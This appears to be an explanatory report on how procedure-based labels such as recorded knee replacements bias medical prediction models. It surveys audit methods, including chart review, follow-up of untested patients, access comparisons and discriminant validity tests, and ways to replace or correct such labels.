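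On these figures, only 8 of every 91 potentially appropriate knees had a timely replacement, which would make the treatment propensity about 9%. That is probably too low for people in clear need, because more than half of the unreplaced knees did not have severe symptoms. Counting only the unreplaced knees with severe symptoms raises the propensity to at most 18%. The criteria also did not include whether people wanted surgery. The share of operations that were premature is less certain, since Northwestern University (2020) reports about 25%, apparently with a different denominator. Even so, a label of 0 in such a group is very weak evidence about whether a person could benefit from a new knee.

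### Training on pain instead of surgery

Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes a study that used the same dataset but a different label. Computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain each patient reported in a knee. Patients can report pain whether or not a doctor decides to treat it.

The choice of label matters in this dataset because the groups with more pain were less likely to have surgery. Black participants reported severe pain in 58% of observations, compared with 38% for participants overall, and their X-rays showed arthritis more often. Yet their odds of knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other participants. Lower-income participants also had more pain, but their odds of surgery were 0.63 times those of people with higher incomes. A model trained to predict surgery would learn from fewer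 operations in these groups.

The researchers wanted to know why Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade. The cause could be damage that the grade misses, or something outside the knee, such as stress. They first measured the gap in average pain between the groups on a 0-to-100 scale. They then used regression to compare patients with the same grade, and then patients with the same score from the network. If the gap shrinks in either comparison, the measure used there accounts for part of it.

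| Comparison | Gap in pain score | Share accounted for by the standard grade | Share accounted for by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The network would also produce this result if it had learned to recognise race from the X-ray and assigned more pain to Black patients. But its scores predicted pain better than the standard grade even within each racial group. A version trained on data with no Black patients could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did. This is good evidence that the grade misses real damage. Versions trained on equally large but diverse data accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The extra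 could come from types of damage that are more common in Black patients' knees, but it is harder to rule out that some of it comes from recognising race.

More than half of the racial gap in pain remained after the researchers took the network's score into account, so the results do not support Leskovec's general claim to Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee". UNC School of Medicine summarises a report on the study that stressed psychological and social causes, including stress from systemic racism. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

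Hill and colleagues, who trained their own network on pain scores from the same dataset, explained 14%. Accuracy can be misleading when an outcome is rare. One version of their network was 96% accurate at predicting whether a knee's pain score was worse than 50, but it identified only 4 of the 472 knees with such scores. Almost all of its correct predictions were for knees that were not that painful.

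Leskovec and colleagues simulated how the choice of arthritis measure might affect surgery, using a simple rule that made patients eligible if they had both severe pain and severe arthritis. With the standard grade, 11% of Black patients' knees were eligible. With the network's score, and the same total number of knees classed as severe, the share rose to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative. It does not show that the additional patients would benefit from a new knee, and the data did not include how surgeons reached their decisions. Pain is also a proxy, since people with the same joint damage can feel and report it differently. But unlike records of surgery, pain reports are available for people who never saw a surgeon.

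### Surgery as the correct answer for a language model

A procedure label can affect conclusions about AI even when nobody trains a model on it. Wu and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek by comparing its answers with whether each patient had a joint replacement, so "fit" counted as correct only for patients who had one.

All 292 patients were in hospital, already had a joint replacement scheduled and met the criteria for one. The operation went ahead for 257 (88%) and not for the other 35. A program that classified every patient as fit would have scored 88%, compared with 58.6% for the best DeepSeek version. The table compares DeepSeek-Chat with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, each with and without access to 21 medical guidelines. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

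| Version | Operated patients judged fit | Other patients judged unfit | Agreement with the record | Average of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 47.1% | 62.9% | 49.0% | 55.0% |
| Chat with guidelines | 47.5% | 62.9% | 49.3% | 55.2% |
| R1 | 58.4% | 48.6% | 57.2% | 53.5% |
| R1 with guidelines | 59.1% | 54.3% | 58.6% | 56.7% |
| Calling everyone fit | 100% | 0% | 88.0% | 50.0% |

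Without guidelines, R1 matched the record more often than Chat did because it labeled more patients "fit" and most patients in the group had the operation. When patients who had surgery and patients who did not were weighted equally, R1 did slightly worse than Chat. Even the best version labeled 59% of the operated patients and 46% of the others fit, and that difference could be due to chance because only 35 patients did not have surgery.

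Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models helped junior doctors. With the best version's advice, the doctors' agreement with the record on fitness rose from 76.0% to 88.0%. They would also have scored 88.0% by calling everyone fit, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether they judged patients better or became more willing to call them fit.

The scoring also penalises a model for advising against a dangerous operation if surgeons performed it. Wu and colleagues say that using surgery as the standard is a major limitation. A developer who used such scores to choose or adjust a language model would favour the one that best imitates the hospital's past decisions.

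## How can the error be found when true need was never recorded?

An auditor needs information from outside the label to find label bias, because a model that copies unequal access will closely match the procedure records it learned from. There are five main ways to get this information.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare illness between groups at the same score | A measure of severity that does not depend on who had treatment | Whether one group has to be sicker to get the same score |
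| Have experts review charts | A sample that includes people without an operation | How many people in need the label missed |
| Follow people who went without a test or treatment | Their later health | Whether doctors overlooked people who were ill |
| Compare places or periods | A difference in access that is unrelated to illness | How much the label depends on access |
| Compare how well the model predicts different outcomes | One outcome it should predict and one it should not | Whether the scores follow insurance, for example, more closely than health |

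### Comparing illness at the same score

An auditor can find the error by sorting patients into bands of similar scores and comparing how ill each group is within a band. Comparing counts of chronic conditions revealed the error in the cost-based algorithm, and UK Biobank's blood tests provided an independent measure for checking diagnoses.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing clinical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for the measure of need. The measure must not derive from the training label or the features behind that label, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. A clinician must also be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of care. For a model that predicts knee replacement from X-rays, a count of specialist visits would fail because it measures use of care, and a damage grade from the same X-rays would fail because the model already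 uses those images. A pain questionnaire given to everyone could meet all three. If no available measure does, *RISED* recommends finding a better one before judging the model.

Even a good measure can mislead, because two groups may describe the same pain differently and the sicker of two patients would not always benefit more from surgery. The check also can't detect a shortfall that both groups share. If only 35% of the people in need had surgery in each group, equal scores would correspond to equal illness across the groups, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. This limitation is serious in epilepsy, where most candidates of every race go without surgery.

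### Reviewing charts of people who had no operation

Expert review can find a shared shortfall only if the experts also read the charts of people who had no operation. In the earlier example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom need surgery, and surgeons operate on 140 of them in A and 70 in B. Experts who read only the charts of operated patients will find that all of them needed surgery, so the label will look perfect in both groups. Their review cannot measure treatment propensity, because that also depends on the people who needed surgery but didn't have it.

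Suppose the experts also read 100 randomly chosen charts of unoperated patients in each group. On average they will find 7 people in need in A and 14 in B. At those rates, about 60 of the 860 unoperated patients in A were missed, and about 130 of the 930 in B. Treatment propensity is therefore 140/200, or 70%, in A and 70/200, or 35%, in B. These estimates are rough because only 100 charts were read per group, and the 95% intervals are about 54% to 85% in A and 25% to 49% in B.

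Such estimates are even less stable when reviewers find few missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers, while only 40 of the 400 with a normal scan have a biopsy, which finds 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Scaling up to all 500 people gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and if they had found one, it would have been 87%.

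Auditors can use reviewers' time better by choosing charts deliberately. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of AI-generated labels that mark job adverts as remote or not. The audit sorts the adverts into ten bands by how likely the label is to flag them, then samples flagged and unflagged adverts from every band. Reviewers do not see the pay, because a high salary may make them more inclined to call the job remote. In a surgical audit, reviewers should not see whether the patient had the operation, since they might assume that a colleague who operated had good reason to.

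Experts can still be wrong about what would have happened. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients whose hearts had stopped. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had limited life support or the patient had another fatal complication. Three to five experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as "imperfect reference signals" because no one can check them. The estimates were still useful, because models with similar AUROCs for patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the others.

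Charts also depend on access to care. A person who never saw a specialist may have no X-ray or pain score on file, so reviewers may underestimate need in the same group that the label misses. People who never reached the hospital have no chart to review.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Cronin and Vickers' example illustrates *verification bias*, an error in measuring a test's accuracy that arises when the test's result affects who gets the definitive examination. Medical researchers have written about this bias since at least the 1970s but have often overlooked it in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

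When a needle sample from a thyroid lump gives no clear answer, doctors usually get a firm diagnosis only if a surgeon removes the lump. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis of indeterminate thyroid nodules* warns that AI models trained and tested on patients who had surgery probably look more accurate than they would be among all the patients doctors assess.

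Computer scientists call the general problem *selective labels*, meaning that researchers know the outcome only for people whom an earlier decision selected for testing or treatment. Benefit from surgery is a selective label because nobody can observe how a person who didn't have surgery would have done with a new knee. A developer can label such people 0, a practice that Chang and colleagues studied for untested patients. The developer can also leave them out, but then the model is trained only on people selected for surgery, who are an unusual group.

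### Following patients whom doctors did not test

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) found a way to learn about the people without labels. They studied 246,265 visits to one American hospital's emergency department and asked whether doctors were testing the right patients for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. The definitive test is *catheterization*, in which a doctor passes an instrument into the arteries and looks for a blockage on X-ray. Some patients have a less invasive stress test first. Doctors ordered at least one of these tests in 2.9% of visits.

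The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient received a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) or bypass surgery within 10 days of the visit, so their label was also a procedure label. They trained a model on tested patients and used it to score everyone.

If the scores were accurate, testing the high-risk untested patients in the held-out data would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors actually found in that data. The researchers considered this implausible because doctors have information that the model lacks, such as the *electrocardiogram* (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every patient in the highest-risk untested group. They therefore used the model only to identify groups whom doctors might have overlooked, then looked at what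 happened to those patients.

Within 30 days, 1.1% of eligible untested patients had a serious cardiac event, such as heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. In the small group with the highest scores, 15.6% did. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk is above about 2%.

Doctors might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. To test this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded people with signs of serious illness, then looked only at patients who had not had an ECG, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest of four risk bands, 4.3% of these patients had a serious event. That is lower than the 7.5% among all untested patients in the band, so doctors did have information the model lacked. But it is still more than twice the 2% threshold.

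An auditor could follow unoperated patients in the same way, looking for growing disability in people with arthritis or injuries, and for deaths in people with epilepsy. But a bad outcome shows only that a person was ill, not that surgery would have helped. Follow-up can also repeat the bias in the label. Apart from deaths, Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see only events that brought patients back to the same health system, so patients who had trouble returning would have looked healthier than they were.

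### Comparing places and periods with different access

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used chance differences between shifts to find out whether more testing would have helped. Some triage teams are quicker than others to suspect a heart problem, and patients do not choose which team is on duty. For each patient, the researchers calculated the testing rate among everyone else seen on the same shift. They compared patients' health over the following year, adjusting for predicted risk and for the hour, day and time of year.

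On average, more testing made no detectable difference. But among patients in the highest of five risk bands, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts had a death rate about 2.5 percentage points (about a third) lower than those on the lowest-testing shifts.

This conclusion assumes that patients on different shifts were equally ill and that the shift affected their later health only through testing. Age, sex, race and income did not differ significantly between shifts, though predicted risk differed very slightly. Low-risk patients did not benefit from high-testing shifts, which makes it less likely that those shifts gave better care overall.

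The size of the effect is harder to believe. In the paper's example of high-risk patients arriving on a Monday evening, the testing rate rises only from 16.8% in the lowest-testing tenth of shifts to 19.9% in the highest-testing tenth. If that were typical, most of the extra tests would each have had to save a life within a year. In another analysis in the paper, the rates range from 5.8% to 32.3%, which would mean about one life saved for every ten extra tests, a more plausible figure. The method also can't show whether patients whom no shift would have tested needed a test.

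Auditors can also use larger differences in access. Hospitals have fewer staff at weekends, and in national Medicare claims, patients who arrived the day before a weekend had fewer tests at every level of predicted risk. Hospitals in high-testing regions tested more patients at every risk level. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that regional comparisons can mislead, because people in different regions may also differ in how ill they are.

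A surgical audit could compare knee replacements before and after a hospital closed some of its operating theatres. If patients were equally ill in both periods, the change in the label, recorded knee replacements, would reflect a change in access to surgery. The comparison would not show which rate matched patients' need, since some of the lost operations may have been unnecessary. Back injections also fell after Medicare began to require approval for them, and some of those lost injections may have been unnecessary too.

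### A heart model that ranked patients backwards

Selective labels can make a model less accurate, and Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that such labels can also make it rank patients in the wrong order. The researchers wanted to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, from an ECG. They took three large neural networks that other researchers had trained on ECGs and trained them further on patients who had catheterization at a city teaching hospital. The label was 1 if the patient had a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days.

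Among catheterized patients, the networks predicted this label with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then scored patients from 65,854 emergency visits that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test, and checked who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days. The AUROCs for predicting these events were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

Their explanation is that some cases of the disease do not show up on an ECG. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Many of the catheterized patients with normal ECGs therefore have the disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to associate a normal one with disease. The table applies this reasoning to the settings of the researchers' simulation, in which an ECG cannot detect 70% of cases.

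| Share with the disease | Everyone | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most normal ECG | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal ECG | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that those with normal ECGs are at higher risk, but it would be wrong about untested patients. In the simulation, its AUROC among untested patients was 0.38, which is worse than chance. This reversal occurred only when testing was selective and a large share of cases were undetectable.

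Schubert and colleagues then trained separate models for different forms of the disease, using data on 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had catheterization. They evaluated these models on the untested American patients. A model for completely blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709 for serious events. A model for unstable angina, in which the ECG can be normal, had an AUROC of 0.310, and a model for all forms together had 0.517.

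The unstable angina result may also have a simpler cause. Unstable angina does not kill heart muscle, so a model that learns to identify it may give low scores to people having more dangerous heart attacks. The model's AUROC for serious events was only 0.402 even among catheterized patients, so the move to untested patients does not explain the whole reversal. Serious events are also an imperfect measure of missed disease because they can have other causes. Still, the three American networks failed in a similar way, and the simulation shows that selective testing alone can produce such a failure.

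Weighting can sometimes correct the problem. The developer gives each tested patient a weight of (1 − e)/e, where e is that patient's probability of being tested, so that patients who resemble the untested count for more. In the simulation, weights based on the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.378. Weights that also used the other information behind the doctors' decisions raised it to 0.638, even though the final model still used only the ECG. Training on detectable cases alone also gave 0.638, but its probabilities were less accurate because they left out the undetectable cases. A developer therefore needs to know either what led doctors to test or which type of disease each patient had. Weighting cannot fully correct for decisions based on a doctor's unrecorded impressions.

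Other methods estimate a model's performance without correcting the model. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate the largest average error a model could have in the whole population. Developers need detailed population data on only some of the factors that determined who entered the dataset, and averages and variances for the rest. But the dataset must contain all these factors, so unrecorded impressions are a problem here too. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adds that when patients also differ between hospitals, correcting only for selective labels can still give a wrong estimate of how well a model will work at a new hospital.

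A similar reversal could occur in surgery. Suppose patients whose knee X-rays show little damage reach a surgeon only if their pain is extreme. A model trained on a surgical clinic's X-rays might then associate mild damage with a higher chance of an operation, and a family doctor who used it would refer the wrong people.

### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

The last check concerns discriminant validity. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this idea into a statistical test. The auditor chooses one or more *permissible* outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for what the model should predict, and an *impermissible* outcome, which it should not be predicting. The model must satisfy

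E[L(impermissible)] > E[L(permissible)] for every permissible outcome

where E[L] is the average prediction error. Before comparing errors, the auditor converts the model's scores into calibrated probabilities for each outcome separately. The test starts from the assumption that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one, and the model passes only if the data give strong evidence against this.

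Suppose a spine clinic suspects that its model, trained on past operations, mainly identifies people with private insurance. The permissible outcome could be severe disability, measured with a questionnaire that the model does not use, and the impermissible outcome would be private insurance. If the scores predict insurance as accurately as they predict disability, the model should fail the test.

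Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admissions test scores and earlier grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race. For 91% of applicants, it predicted race with less error than it predicted grades or passing the bar exam. The COMPAS risk score also failed, because Coston could not show that it predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, because the sample may simply have been too small.

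A failure can also result from how common the outcomes are. One of Coston's error measures is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a model gives every patient the average probability, its log loss is 0.69 for an outcome that affects half of patients but only 0.28 for one that affects 8%. Even random scores would therefore fail the test if 8% of the clinic's patients had a particular type of insurance and half were severely disabled, but would pass if the percentages were reversed.

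In Coston's data, for example, about 8% of the law school applicants were in the highest income group, and the model could barely identify them (AUROC 0.54). The model still failed the test for income because its error was lower for income than for grades in 92% of applicants. Calibrating the scores does not solve this problem, so an auditor should choose outcomes that are about equally common.

Coston describes passing as "necessary but not sufficient" for validity. If a model passes the test for insurance, its predictions could still depend on how far patients live from the hospital. The permissible outcome may also be biased. If the clinic used recorded operations as that outcome, a model trained on operations could pass by predicting them very well, even if it partly learned who had the insurance to pay for them.

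## What can replace or correct the procedure label?

Once an audit has found that a procedure label misses people in need, a developer can choose a different label, correct the old one mathematically or limit what the model learns from it. Predicting the old label more accurately will not help. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues describe the *oracle test*, a thought experiment in which a developer imagines a model that predicts its label perfectly and asks what would still be wrong. A perfect model of recorded knee replacements would give a score of 0 to everyone who will not be referred for surgery, including people with the worst knees.

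A model to help a family doctor decide which patients with knee arthritis to refer to a surgeon could use any of at least six alternatives to the procedure label. The choice affects which patients are identified as in need.

### Written criteria applied to charts

The most direct replacement is a written list of conditions that make someone a candidate, which a person or program checks against each chart. Fennig and colleagues did this for epilepsy surgery at the adult clinic of Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Patients were eligible for an evaluation if their seizures started in one part of the brain, two suitable drug treatments had failed, nothing ruled surgery out and they had not already had an operation. Two neurologists read the notes of 94 patients and discussed doubtful cases with the head of the service. Six language models from Google and OpenAI then answered the same questions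 from the same Hebrew notes, without being trained on past operations.

The best single model, GPT-5 mini, found 95% of the patients the neurologists judged eligible and excluded 96% of the others. The larger GPT-5 found only 77% of the eligible patients. A majority vote of the six models found every eligible patient, and 88% of the patients it flagged were eligible.

Of the 29 patients who met the criteria, 13 had no record that anyone had considered surgery. The other 16 had such a record, and seven of them went on to have an operation. A procedure label would have been 1 for those seven and 0 for the other 22. The published counts seem to include the seven among the 29, although the criteria should have excluded them. If so, 13 of the 22 candidates who still had a decision to make had no record that anyone had considered surgery.

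The models could also help explain why a patient had no operation. Their majority vote always matched the neurologists' judgment on whether a doctor had considered surgery. It identified 91% of the patients who had rejected surgery, though a quarter of the patients it flagged had not rejected it. Doctors' notes can therefore sometimes supply information that claims data lack.

These results come from one specialist clinic. About 22 patients were eligible, so a single missed case changes the sensitivity by four or five percentage points. The study also did not test whether such screening leads to more referrals.

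Charts also depend on access to care. Fennig and colleagues excluded six patients whose notes contained too little information to use. When the remaining notes did not establish that two treatments had failed, both the neurologists and the models had to answer no. This rule prevents false alerts, but it also assigns a 0 to anyone whose doctor wrote little or never tried a second medicine. The neurologists and the models read the same notes, so their agreement cannot reveal this error.

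For knee replacement, the result also depends on whose criteria the developer uses. Pagadala and colleagues applied the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' criteria to 402 patients in Chicago and rated the operation appropriate for 314, possibly appropriate for 88 and rarely appropriate for none. A label that marks nearly four in five patients as appropriate is little help in deciding who should go first. *Variability of indication criteria in knee and hip replacement* used stricter criteria and classified 25.5% of the knee replacements performed as inappropriate, with a range of 7.3% to 41.7% between hospitals.

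It also matters whether the criteria cover symptoms. *Measuring appropriate need for unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (Klasan, Luger and colleagues, 2021) reports that studies based on X-rays alone suggest up to 49% of patients with knee arthritis are suitable for a partial replacement, in which the surgeon replaces only the damaged part of the joint. Under the Academy's criteria, which also cover symptoms, the operation was appropriate for 13 of the 402 patients in Chicago (3%). Differences between the patients are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

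### Panels of experts

Researchers often ask a panel of experts to write the criteria. The best-known method comes from RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California at Los Angeles. Brook, Chassin and colleagues (1991) explain in *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies* that randomised trials often take place under ideal conditions, so a judgement about ordinary patients has to combine their results with other studies and expert opinion.

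*Appropriateness in Patient Care* quotes a definition under which a procedure is appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing. Benefits include pain relief and longer life, and harms include death, complications, anxiety and time lost from work.

Fitch's *The Rand/UCLA appropriateness method user's manual* (2001) explains how to judge whether an operation is appropriate. Researchers review the evidence and list the combinations of symptoms, test results and past treatment that might affect the decision. A panel, typically of nine experts, rates the operation for each combination from 1 (harms far outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits far outweigh harms). The experts then meet, discuss their differences and rate again. The operation is appropriate if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it falls in between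 or the experts seriously disagree.

The meetings are expensive, but the ratings apply to types of patient, so a program can then label thousands of people cheaply if their records contain the necessary facts. The panel can also rate types of patient on whom surgeons seldom operate. But most panel members are likely to be doctors, and if doctors generally trust X-rays more than patients' reports of pain, the label will also give more weight to X-rays.

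Many patients may also end up in the uncertain category. Mandalia, Le Breton and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Appropriate Anatomic Total Shoulder Arthroplasty*, applied an algorithm based on such a panel to 774 people who had received an artificial shoulder. It classified 23.9% as appropriate, 17.8% as inappropriate and 58.3% as inconclusive. A developer could drop the inconclusive patients, count them all as cases, or count them all as non-cases, and each choice would produce a different label.

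Choices like this can change what a model predicts for an individual while barely affecting its measured accuracy. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) is about predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, the same problem for which Shen and colleagues used expert estimates. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of the 2,676 patients studied, so nobody knows whether those 1,650 would have recovered. For 1,428 of them, three members of a panel of 38 specialists had each estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment. The researchers labelled the unknown outcomes in ten ways and trained a model on each version. The table describes five of these versions.

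| Label for patients with unknown outcomes | AUROC for patients with known outcomes | Patients with unknown outcomes whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| None (left out of training) | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| No recovery for anyone | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| All three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| The most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

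For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one of the ten models put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. Doctors often use a 1% threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment, so these differences could lead to deaths. Rescaling the scores would not make the models agree, because 74 patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's.

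The panel's labels are somewhat too optimistic because the researchers converted each estimate to the top of its range, so "5% to 10%" became 10%. This conversion does not explain the whole spread, since three of the models in the table did not use the experts' estimates.

Labelling everyone "no recovery" assumes that the doctors' decisions were correct, just as using a procedure label assumes that people without an operation did not need one. That choice produced the most pessimistic predictions, and a test on patients with known outcomes would not have singled it out. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest predicting something that developers can know, such as how experts judged similar cases. A knee model could predict what share of a panel would refer the patient, which would at least describe its label accurately.

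### Asking patients about pain and function

A questionnaire can reach people who have never seen a surgeon, and it doesn't require an expert to interpret a chart. The network trained on pain reports detected knee damage that the standard X-ray grade misses.

The same people can look quite different when judged by function than when judged by surgery. *Comparing the functional impact of knee replacements in two cohorts* covers two American studies of people with painful knee arthritis, one of them the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Participants in both studies were 66 years old on average at the start. Their function scores (higher is worse) were 19.6 in the Osteoarthritis Initiative and 24.3 in the other study. After four years, 18.6% of people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative had at least one artificial knee, compared with 35.0% in the other study after five years. The extra year and the worse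 function explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

Patients have to complete the questionnaire before treatment. If a developer uses scores from the end of a study, patients whose operations succeeded will look as if they never needed surgery.

Pain scores from routine records have gaps too. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* used the records of 33,553 American adults with knee arthritis, but only 20,030 had a pain score within 90 days of their X-ray. If people with poor access to care are less likely to have a score, a label taken from such records will leave out more of them. Sending everyone a questionnaire would reduce the problem, but it costs more and some people will not reply.

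The same study sorted the patients with pain scores into three types. Black patients were over-represented in the type with more pain than their X-rays would suggest, and under-represented in the type with severe X-ray damage and several other illnesses. A label based on pain would therefore probably include more Black patients than one based on X-rays.

Pain and poor function do not always mean that a new knee would help. Many people in the two cohorts also had other painful joints. Patients also want different things from surgery. According to *Indication criteria for total hip or knee arthroplasty in osteoarthritis*, some want to continue an active life while others want to manage everyday tasks, so a score that one person finds acceptable may be unbearable to another.

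### Predicting who would benefit

Of all these targets, expected benefit comes closest to the definition of surgical need. For a patient with features x, it is

benefit(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | x]

where Y₁ is the patient's health a year from now with surgery, Y₀ is their health at the same time without it, and E means the average over similar patients. Nobody can observe both for the same knee.

Suppose a patient's pain is 70 out of 100 today and would be 25 in a year with surgery or 60 without it. The operation reduces pain at that point by 35 points. A before-and-after comparison would show a reduction of 45, because it includes 10 points of improvement that would have happened anyway. This error is likely in practice, because people tend to seek an operation when their pain is at its worst.

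*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) calls the general problem *target specification bias*. It arises when a label does not match the target as decision-makers define it, usually because the label records what happened, while decision-makers want to know what would happen under particular conditions.

Tal's main example is a 1990s project to help doctors decide which patients with pneumonia to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86, and the death records seemed reliable. But a second, more readable model trained on the same data predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The doctors needed to know who would die if everyone received the same care. A hospital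 that relied on the scores might have sent home the patients who most needed admission.

More data from the same hospital or a more accurate count of deaths would have repeated the error. Tal therefore argues that choosing a better label cannot completely solve the problem, and recommends physicists' approach to atomic clocks. The official definition of a second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists estimate how far each clock departs from that ideal and report the remaining uncertainty. Developers would likewise have to state which conditions they hold equal and study how real care differs from them.

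A developer who wants to predict the benefit of knee replacement has to decide what quality of surgery to assume. Non-White Medicare patients more often had the operation at low-volume hospitals, where complications are more common. A model trained on those patients' real results could predict less benefit for them and lead to fewer referrals, even though the hospitals are at fault. Predicting how much each patient would benefit from equally good care would avoid this, but a patient who will have surgery at a weaker hospital also needs to know the risks there. Tal accepts that patients, doctors and insurers may want different things from the same prediction and recommends consulting all of them.

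Even with a clear target, the data may not support an estimate. Standard methods assume that the recorded features include everything that affected both the decision to operate and the result. They also assume that every type of patient had some chance of surgery and some chance of going without. If surgeons almost never operate on people with severe pain and a nearly normal X-ray, the records will contain few examples of what surgery would do for them. A randomised trial removes the need for the first assumption, but it provides little evidence about types of patient it did not enrol.

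### Correcting the label mathematically

A developer who cannot collect new labels can try to estimate how many 1s are missing. In the simplest form of positive-unlabeled learning, the developer assumes that everyone in need has the same treatment propensity, s, and divides each score by s.

The developer needs outside information to estimate s. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) calls such information an *anchor*. One anchor is the overall rate of need, perhaps from a survey. Another is the assumption that at least one type of patient is certain to be in need. Under that assumption, the highest score in the data equals s.

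In group A of the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 people need surgery and 140 have it, and severe patients score 0.448. With the survey anchor, s is 140/200, or 0.70. Dividing 0.448 by 0.70 gives 0.64, the correct probability that a severe patient needs surgery. If the developer instead assumes that all severe patients need surgery, s is 0.448 and the corrected score is 1 rather than 0.64.

The correction fails when propensity varies between groups. Group B has the same need as group A but only 70 operations, and its severe patients score 0.224. If a survey shows only that 400 people need surgery across both groups, s appears to be 210/400, or 0.525. Severe patients then get corrected scores of 0.85 in A and 0.43 in B, although the true probability is 0.64 in both. Dividing everyone's score by the same number also leaves the order of the queue unchanged. To correct the scores in both groups,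 the developer needs a separate estimate of need for each, which would take something like the Ontario survey.

Treatment complicates the correction further because it changes patients' health. Suppose a developer predicts who will be diagnosed with severe disability next year instead of who will have an operation. Some patients will avoid disability because they receive a new knee, so the model will predict low risk for people like them, as happened with asthma. Treated patients may also see doctors more often, which makes their remaining problems more likely to be recorded.

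Guerdan and colleagues found a pattern like the second one when they reanalysed data on the algorithm that predicted medical costs. Among people outside the extra-care programme, a label based on high cost missed 39% of those with high medical need and wrongly included 37% of those without it. Among people in the programme, it missed 13% and wrongly included 64%. A single correction for everyone would therefore be wrong for both groups.

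Their method corrects for treatment and label errors together. It uses the same equation as before, p = n·s + (1 − n)·u, but n is now the probability of the true outcome under a given treatment, and s and u have separate values for treated and untreated people. To predict disability without surgery, a developer would first estimate s and u among untreated people, then estimate everyone's chance of treatment. The developer would then train the final model only on untreated people, giving more weight to those who resemble treated patients and adjusting the penalty for each prediction error to allow for wrong labels.

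Guerdan and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. The table covers the setting closest to a procedure label, in which the records missed 40% of true cases among untreated people and contained no false cases. The task for each model was to predict the true outcome a person would have without treatment.

| How the model was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, ignoring treatment | 54% |
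| Recorded outcomes, allowing for treatment | 51% |
| True outcomes, ignoring treatment | 62% |
| Both corrections, with estimated error rates | 69% |
| Both corrections, with the true error rates | 74% |
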